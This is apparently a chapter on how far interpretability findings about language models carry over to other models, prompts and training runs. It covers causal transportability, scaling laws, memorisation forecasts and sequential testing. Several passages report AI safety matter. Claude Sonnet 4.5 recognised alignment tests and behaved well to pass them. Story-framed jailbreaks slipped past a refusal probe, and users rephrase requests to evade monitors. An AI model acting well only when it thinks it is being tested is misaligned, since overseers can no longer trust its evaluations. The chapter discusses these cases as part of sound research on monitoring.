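McCann had to run the new checkpoint to adapt an old dictionary to it. Every other test described so far also examined the setting to which someone wanted to extend a finding. Often this is impossible, because the model may not exist yet, its developer may keep the weights private, or users may not have typed the relevant inputs yet. Hume's problem of induction rules out certainty in such cases, but scientists routinely extrapolate, and some extrapolations have much better support than others.

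### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists give a substance to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people, because testing it on people would be unethical. The rat study helps only if rats resemble people in the respects that matter for this substance. But to establish that, toxicologists seem to need to know how the substance acts in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who uses this example in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

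One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less researchers know, because they know of fewer differences between the settings. A researcher who studies Pythia-14M and then writes about language models in general is relying on simple induction.

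Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the case they can study, then compare that case with the target only at the stages where a difference is most likely and would matter. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why late stages are especially useful. If every influence on the outcome has to pass through one late stage, a bottleneck, and the influence reaches that stage in the target, then any earlier differences did not stop it and researchers don't need to examine them.

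Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them also had more liver cancer, but many of those people had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and people did not. A characteristic mutation also appeared both in the cells of exposed rats and in human cells in laboratory dishes. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to people without running the full experiment on people. Khosrowi notes that at least one philosopher doubts whether even this example escapes the circle.

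### Process tracing with induction heads

Researchers can compare the stages of the induction circuit in the same way. An earlier head records which token came before each position, the induction head uses that record to find the token that followed the current one last time, and the model then makes that token more likely as the next output.

A researcher who has traced all three stages in a small model can test whether a large one continues repeated text in the same way by comparing only the induction head's search. A head can't pick out the right token unless an earlier component has recorded what came before that token, so the researcher doesn't need to find the earlier component. The researcher can run the usual test with repeated random sequences on the large model, look for a head that attends to the right token, and ablate that head to see whether the token becomes less likely. The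 sequences should vary in length, because otherwise a head could pass by always looking back the same number of tokens.

There is also some reason to expect a match between models before testing for one. Trott suggests that induction heads are good candidates for generalisation because they work on sequences of tokens, which every language model processes, and help predict the next token, which every language model learns to do. Researchers also did not find induction heads by starting from a human concept and searching for a component that fitted it.

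But the same comparison would have misled someone who wanted to know about few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models rely mainly on function vector heads for few-shot learning, even though they also have induction heads. Because small and large models both have induction heads, it had been natural to conclude that few-shot learning depends on them in both. In Steel's terms, induction heads were not a bottleneck for few-shot learning, because the larger models had another route. Knowing whether a stage is a bottleneck in the target requires knowledge of the target, so the reasoning is still circular, though less so.

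Language models probably have few convenient bottlenecks. Any later layer can read the residual stream, so a signal can often bypass a particular head. Some heads also have substitutes, such as the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small. The complete activations of one layer, at all token positions, are a bottleneck, since everything afterwards depends on them. But they are hard to compare between models, because two models may arrange the same information differently, as the rotated dictionaries showed.

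### Predicting what nobody has tried

Khosrowi accepts that process tracing can work but thinks it suits only problems where the effect has already been observed. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused the cancer. Governments more often want to predict what a new policy will do. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, partly because people hung them up properly. In a region that has never had free nets, there are no data on whether people will hang them up or use them for fishing. Handing out nets there would provide those data, but it would also make the first region's results redundant.

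Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can test their target more easily than policymakers can, because they can disable an attention head without harming anyone and restore it afterwards. They still face the extrapolator's circle, in which justifying an extrapolation requires learning so much about the target that the extrapolation is no longer needed. For these models, though, the problem is mostly the time and compute that testing takes. Process tracing helps because testing one stage of a mechanism takes less of both than repeating the whole search for a circuit.

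The difficulty remains for a model that nobody has trained yet. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes caught in the new region. A developer could similarly test small models trained on the data intended for the large one. That would show whether the new data change the mechanism, but not whether the larger size does.

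### Transportability

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) approach the problem from causal inference, the study of drawing conclusions about causes from data. They complain that researchers usually list threats to generalisation but seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They study those assumptions under the name "transportability".

In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment on every age group. New York's population is older, so the overall effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

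$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is the age group, and $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the treatment to $x$ instead of observing who takes it. The star marks New York. The formula weights the trial's age-specific effects by the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

It holds under these conditions:

- Within each group $z$, the treatment has the same effect in both places. Any other difference between the cities must have no influence on the outcome once $x$ and $z$ are fixed.
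- The treatment does not change which group someone belongs to. Age qualifies, but blood pressure measured after the treatment does not.
- The trial measured the effect in every group that occurs in the target, and someone knows how common each group is there.

To apply this to a language model, suppose a researcher ablates one attention head and measures how much the logit difference falls. In this invented example, the ablation costs 3.0 logits on prompts written from template A and 0.4 on prompts from template B. Average effects can be weighted in the same way as probabilities. If 90% of prompts follow template A, the average cost is

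$$0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 2.74$$

and if only 20% do, it is

$$0.2 \times 3.0 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.92$$

The head seems three times as important in the first set of prompts, although the model and the head's effect on each template are the same. If a paper reported only the average of 2.74, readers couldn't work out the average for their own prompts. If it reported the two separate effects, they could do so by counting how often each template occurs.

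Now suppose that 20% of users' prompts follow template A, 50% follow template B and 30% follow template C, which the researcher never tried. If $c$ is the cost on template C, the average is

$$0.2 \times 3.0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.3c = 0.8 + 0.3c$$

If $c$ is 3.0, the average is 1.7. If ablating the head improves the model's answers on template C, so that $c$ is −2, the average is 0.2. The formula requires a measured effect for each template, so it can't determine which average is correct, and more prompts from A and B would not provide the effect on C. Assuming that C behaves like A because the sentences look alike would be simple induction again.

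### When the groups hide a difference

The formula can also fail for templates that the researcher did test. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that uses language skill in place of age. Skill has no influence on the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, weighting by skill would give the wrong answer, because people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and so respond differently.

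A template can stand in for another factor, such as word order, in the same way. Suppose the ablation's effect depends on word order, with a drop of 3.2 logits when the indirect object comes first and 1.2 when it comes second. If 90% of the test prompts from template A put it first, the average drop for template A is 3.0. If users write the two orders equally often, the average is 2.2, even though the template has not changed.

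Researchers could avoid this by making the groups smaller, until each prompt is its own group. The first condition would then always hold, because an ablation in a model with fixed weights has the same effect on a given prompt wherever the prompt comes from. But nearly every new prompt would be an untested group. Researchers therefore have to choose groups large enough to measure and hope that they have not overlooked a difference that matters, such as the order of the names.

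The method is much less helpful when the model itself changes. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common each kind of individual is, how strongly one thing affects another, and which things affect which. Weighting corrects only for differences at the first level, which for a language model correspond to a new mix of prompts. A later checkpoint in which the same ablation has half the effect differs at the second level, and a model that uses different heads differs at the third. To know that the effects measured in one checkpoint still apply in another, a researcher would have to measure at least some of them again.

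Pearl and Bareinboim's transportability method starts from knowledge of which mechanisms two populations share, and it can handle differences in some of the others. They say that at least some of what is learned in one population can be carried to the other unless every mechanism might differ. The method is therefore best suited to carrying a finding from one set of prompts to another in the same, unchanged model.

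### Stating what was found

Researchers can't judge whether a finding carries over until they know exactly what was found. Joshi and colleagues argue that words such as "mechanism" and "feature" often leave this unclear. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they claim to have measured (the estimand), the kind of intervention, and the alternative explanations that fit their evidence equally well (the equivalence class).

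They illustrate the last of these with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, Jayabahu could not tell a probe for the secret bit from a probe for the prescribed answer until rivals asked the questions.

Joshi and colleagues also match claims to the rungs of Pearl's causal ladder, using a model that refuses harmful requests as their example. Evidence on one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

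| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
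| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The ladder helps with extrapolation only indirectly, because moving up it strengthens a causal claim without extending the claim to more settings. A claim on the top rung is usually the hardest to establish, yet it concerns a single prompt. Extending a claim to other settings requires a further assumption of the kind Pearl and Bareinboim describe. Joshi and colleagues make the same point, and list as an open problem whether researchers could use such assumptions to predict which prompts an edit will work on before they edit the model.

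They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a particular activation, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with that activation changed. It is harder to check whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows which change to the activations would add that recognition and nothing else.

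It is unclear how often papers overstate their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claims on a higher rung than their methods supported. But they assigned rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field. So the result may reflect loose wording as much as mistaken conclusions.

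Lin and Liu (2026) take a similar position in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. This is weak evidence because the people who classified the papers saw the abstracts, not the full texts. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no such section, though six discussed their assumptions in part.

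### Whether one deployed model needs any of this

Some researchers could reply that they never meant to generalise. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A company that wants to know how its own chatbot decides to refuse is doing idiographic research. It doesn't need the finding to hold for models of other sizes or trained from other random seeds, and a list of specific attention heads may be what it wants.

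A finding about a deployed model may still have to carry over to new settings, because the model receives new inputs and its developer often trains it further. Fine-tuning often made old probes unreliable in Duan's tests, so a company that updates its model has to check its findings again. It can do so directly, since it has both versions. It could also avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged.

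New inputs are harder to avoid. The company is in a good position to apply the transport formula to ordinary use, because the model is fixed and its records show what users type. But people who write jailbreaks look for wordings the developer has not prepared for, so they tend to produce the untested template C. For instance, harmful requests disguised as stories often got past Kramár and colleagues' selected probe.

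Acting on a finding can also change the inputs. Trott recounts Steel's discussion of interventions that alter the system they were meant to improve. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village made two rice harvests a year possible, and at first nearly everyone benefited. Then landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire villagers, and the poorest lost wages. Similarly, once a monitor blocks one kind of request, some users will rephrase it, so the monitor will receive a different mix of prompts from the one the developer tested it on.

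So the objection holds for someone explaining an output that a model has already produced. It also removes most concerns about seeds and model sizes for anyone working with a single model. But it does not help someone who needs to rely on a finding in the future, as most monitoring requires.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) raises a more radical objection, that researchers should judge a method by whether it works and worry less about whether it has found the true mechanism. DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

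Its leading example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

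The team also thinks that proxy tasks would have saved it time on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations, which revealed little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't. This supports the pragmatic approach, since a practical test revealed a failure to generalise that wasn't visible in the usual scores.

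Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it also matters outside that task. The pragmatists largely agree. Google DeepMind's team says its real concern is future models, which it can rarely study directly, and it accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution of inputs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it is also wary of very small models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not generalise.

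The pragmatic approach therefore still extrapolates the success of a method, though not the details of a mechanism. This is often safer. Subtracting a direction can work in two models even if the direction differs between them, because researchers find it afresh in each one, just as they retrain probes. A method can also build up a record of successes and failures across many models, which a particular circuit in one model can't. But that record covers only existing models. Google DeepMind describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available stand-ins for highly capable future models, but those models may still respond differently.

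Joshi and colleagues argue for theory mainly because it can show in advance which changes will make a method fail. For example, one type of autoencoder provably recovers concepts such as sentiment, but only if they vary separately in the data, so it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. That warning is useful, but someone still has to check whether they vary separately in the new setting. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem of reliability, and they go too far if they mean that nobody should trust a method without a proof of what it has identified.

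## Tests that check whether a finding carries over

Extensive testing can make up for some missing theory, but only if a false claim would fail the tests. The earlier cases suggest a six-step procedure for the researcher in the invented example, who found "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M and now wants to know how far that finding extends.

The researcher should begin by naming the population of settings the claim is about. That might be models trained with Pythia's recipe, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, from any seed, at any checkpoint after step 10,000, run on English news and fiction. Otherwise, the claim can easily become broader than its evidence. For example, a label for BERT's neuron 221 based only on Quora questions would have been too broad.

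The next step is to fix the property and a threshold in advance. For example, the researcher could require at least one head whose removal lowers accuracy on noun phrases by 10 percentage points more than removing a random head does. Fixing both beforehand stops the researcher from adjusting the definition until the other models pass. It also prevents a change in the property from being mistaken for a change in the models, as happened when two groups measured "in-context learning" differently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

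Plans sometimes change for good reasons, so it helps to record which decisions came before the results. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) identifies which thresholds the researchers fixed in advance and which checks they added after the first results. It also reports a registered prediction that failed.

Before comparing models, the researcher should measure the noise within one setting by repeating the test on Pythia-14M with new sentences. Otherwise noise can look like a difference between models. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, can differ in many of their features even when the model is the same. Even a yes-or-no property can be noisy. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested passages that Pythia models had reportedly memorised and could not reproduce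 10% to 20% of them word for word. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software were the cause. If the researcher finds no difference between models, they should also check that the test could have detected one, as Wilam did by planting known changes in the data.

The next tests use models and texts that played no part in finding the heads. Changing the seed, checkpoint, size and kind of text one at a time shows which change breaks the finding. A few tests should change several at once, because the effects can interact. These tests catch findings that depend on one particular setting. For example, some truth probes were nearly perfect on their own domain but close to chance on sycophantic lies. The researcher must not adjust anything after seeing the results. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) follows this rule in predicting when further training will make a model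 forget. It fits its predictors to one model, OLMo, applies them unchanged to others, and treats the scores on OLMo as exploratory.

Some tests should cover cases where the claim predicts failure, because a test that every explanation passes can't support any of them. If the heads link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", removing those heads should do no special harm on sentences without such noun phrases. The GPT-2 circuit should have failed when both names were repeated, but it succeeded, which showed that something was wrong with the explanation.

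Finally, the researcher should report the range tested, including the failures. This helps keep readers from assuming, for example, that what holds for Pythia also holds for Qwen2.5. Lan and colleagues likewise recommend testing random or complete samples and reporting negative cases, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the noun phrase heads appear in every seed the researcher tries. Let $q$ be the share of all seeds in the population in which they would be missing. The chance that $n$ independent seeds all have them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

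$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Seeds tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

A success in one model is therefore compatible with failure in 95% of seeds. Success in all nine seeds, the number Trott tested at each model size, would still be compatible with failure in more than a quarter. These are upper limits, so the true failure rate may be zero. One failure in nine seeds raises the limit to about 43%, and it takes 93 seeds with only one failure to bring it down to 5%.

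The bound covers only the population the researcher sampled from. If all 59 seeds are 160-million-parameter models trained on the Pile, the result does not bound the failure rate in larger models or in models trained on Chinese text.

The formula also assumes independent samples, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run aren't independent. Pythia's 154 checkpoints all come from one seed, so for a claim about seeds $n$ is 1 and the bound is 95%, rather than the 1.9% that $n = 154$ would give. Checkpoints can show when a property appears in that run and how long it lasts, but not how often it appears in other runs.

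### Sizes between and beyond those tested

The same formula does not work for model size, because researchers don't choose which sizes to train at random. If the heads appear at 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, it is reasonable to expect them at 1 billion. This interpolation can fail if the heads disappear somewhere between those sizes and then reappear, but testing another model in that range reduces the risk. Expecting the heads at 12 billion is extrapolation, and more tests below 2.8 billion can't rule out a change above it. In Pythia, for instance, term frequency affected accuracy only in the larger models.

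The most familiar extrapolations in this field are scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its number of parameters $p$ and training tokens $d$. A common form is

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large $p$ and $d$ became. Researchers estimate $\epsilon$ and the other constants from small models.

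Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws successfully predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. But when the researchers refitted them to separate samples of 128 training runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged at larger sizes. Far beyond the data, the prediction is mostly $\epsilon$, which data from small models barely constrain.

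This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations. One design, pre-norm, scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, the other design eventually overtook pre-norm if they let each design have its own $\epsilon$, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed that both had the same $\epsilon$.

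Poor tuning can also look like an effect of size. Small models were much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when four combinations of settings were tried at each size, and an accurate one emerged only with 256. Someone who finds a circuit in a large model but not in a small one should therefore check whether the small model was badly trained.

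### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the passages contain private information. A developer would like to know which passages a large model will memorise before paying to train it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict this for Pythia-12B from smaller, fully trained models and from its own early checkpoints. They counted a training sequence as memorised if a model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

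The 12B model also memorised at least 88% of the sequences that the smaller models had memorised, so forecasts based on the smaller models produced few false positives. But a developer who wants to avoid leaks mostly needs high recall, meaning that the forecast finds a large share of the sequences the 12B model memorised.

| Predictor | Approximate share of the 12B model's training cost | Recall |
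|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.197 |
| Finished 1B model | 8% | 0.512 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.795 |
| 12B model, earliest checkpoint tested | 16% | 0.500 |

The early checkpoint found only half of the memorised sequences, slightly fewer than a finished 1B model that took about half as much compute to train. An early draft of the paper reported a recall of 0.918 for the checkpoint and concluded that intermediate checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models. The researchers later traced the high figures to an error in their analysis code. The corrected paper concludes that neither method is reliable without a sizable fraction of the full training compute. For budgets of about 10% of that compute or more, the best predictor was the smallest model they could train with the budget.

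The paper's page at EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, still has the old abstract, which states the withdrawn conclusion. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* repeats that conclusion in one section, although elsewhere it calls the method insufficient and the problem open.

The corrected paper suggests training a small test model with the sensitive passages placed early, so that it sees them before training ends. Later research found that a passage's position in training affects whether a model memorises it, although an earlier result had suggested otherwise. In *Hubble* (2025), memorisation of repeated passages peaked once the models had seen the last copy, then declined. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found a strong recency bias in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. A forecast from a test model that saw the passages early may therefore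 be wrong for a full run that places them late.

Eichin and colleagues obtained more encouraging results from early checkpoints. They combined a model's loss on a passage with measurements of how training affects that loss, such as whether updates from other text tend to undo what the model has learned about the passage. At step 10,000 of Pythia-1B's 143,000 steps, this combination was 90.6% accurate at distinguishing passages that the finished model had memorised from other passages, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone. In Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%. Someone who had tested the loss alone only on the smaller model would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the larger one.

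Eichin and colleagues used 128 test passages, half of them memorised, but memorised passages are much rarer in real training text. Suppose the model memorises 1 passage in 100, and the forecast is right 90.6% of the time for both memorised and unmemorised passages. Only about 9% of the passages it flags would be memorised. They also trained each classifier on some passages from a model and tested it on other passages from the same model, using labels from the end of training. This shows that early checkpoints contain useful information. To forecast a new run, a developer would need a classifier trained on an earlier run that still worked on the new one.

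### Forecasting scores on tasks

Predicting a model's score on a particular task is less reliable than predicting its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to be useful or showed no trend.

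The trend also depended on the experimental set-up. On common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, even though both trained models on the same collection of text. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another task, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training collections seemed better.

Studies sometimes missed a trend only because they tested too narrow a range. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a study whose models all had similar losses found no trend, but the trend was clearer in a study with a wider range of losses. Similarly, a property that looks constant across three similar model sizes could turn out to vary over a wider range of sizes.

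The 39% figure comes from one study's choice of tasks and models, so it may not apply elsewhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods could improve on it. But their results suggest that even a smooth trend supports forecasts only near the tested range and for the same task and set-up.

*Small-Scale Experiments* avoids the problem by predicting only loss. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss. This can help a developer choose between two designs without predicting their scores on any task. Similar loss would not justify carrying over an interpretability finding, because models with similar performance can still work differently inside.

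### Predicting and changing what happens in training

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* argues that researchers should study how training produces a model's properties, because an account of that process could apply to every model it produces. It proposes measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the properties researchers want.

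Prediction is a harder test than description because nobody can fit an explanation to a result that doesn't exist yet. One of the paper's examples is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to pollinate it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

If a method repeatedly succeeded at predicting a property early in training, researchers would be justified in using it on further runs with a similar recipe. But as the paper acknowledges, they could fit a curve to past runs without understanding why the property develops, and they would then have little reason to trust the curve if the recipe changed.

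Intervening during training gives better evidence about causes. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability. This makes it more reasonable to expect the same link in another run that develops the structure, though researchers still have to check that the new run develops it. The paper itself argues for a research programme and doesn't include a new test.

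### Stopping a test early

Comparing settings also requires a sound measurement in each one. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop once they look convincing, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they chose the sample size beforehand. If they check after every hundred prompts, they have many chances to stop when the results look convincing only by luck.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences. These are intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each sample size, that satisfy

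$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 0.95$$

Here $\theta$ is the average score over a stated population of inputs and interventions. The guarantee covers every sample size at once, so the researcher can stop sampling at any point.

The more efficient of Asiaee's two versions uses imaginary bets. For each possible average $m$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$. After $n$ scores, the gambler has

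$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the bet, chosen before seeing $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every $m$ for which the gambler does.

Asiaee applied this to circuits for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. To score a circuit, Asiaee restored its original activations in a corrupted prompt and measured what share of the model's preference for the right name returned. It took 102 samples to certify that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the preference on average, and 357 to certify 95%. Asiaee's simpler version needed 1,875 samples to certify 90%.

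This supports a claim about one model's average with the stated prompts and interventions. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete, since a circuit of only three heads also received the 90% certificate after 110 samples. The score is also capped at 1, so a circuit that overshot the full model, as the original one sometimes did, would count as perfect.

The result of a test can depend heavily on the choice of interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified copy while replacing some of their internal values with those from another image. The two gave the same answer about 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 56% when the chance was 50%.

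The method controls sampling error within a setting, but not the change between settings. Training a new model for every sample could extend it to different seeds, but 102 samples would require 102 training runs.

### What the tests cost without public checkpoints

Most of these tests take little compute if a developer releases checkpoints. Running a model on a piece of text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, and testing a circuit may take only a few hundred short prompts. Tests of memorisation are an exception, because the developer may want to check the whole training set. Running all of it through seven checkpoints would take more than twice as much compute as training the model. To save compute, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,049-token sequence.

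Outsiders who don't have the checkpoints have to train models of their own. The usual estimate of the number of calculations is

$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Training 59 seeds of a 410-million-parameter model would take about as much compute as two runs of a 12-billion-parameter model on the same text. The gap between one small run and one large run widens if the amount of text also grows in proportion to the model. In that case, *Small-Scale Experiments* estimates that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million.

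Even developers who publish their models often don't release the intermediate checkpoints. When Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues were choosing models for their memorisation study, the Cerebras-GPT family had no public checkpoints, and some of the BLOOM models had only three.

Retraining a model can't fully replace its missing checkpoints. A new run will usually have a different seed, so it can help show how often a training recipe produces some property, but not when the original model acquired it. If the final weights are also private, only the developer can test whether the original model has the property at all, and everyone else has to rely on the developer to report failed tests as well as successful ones.
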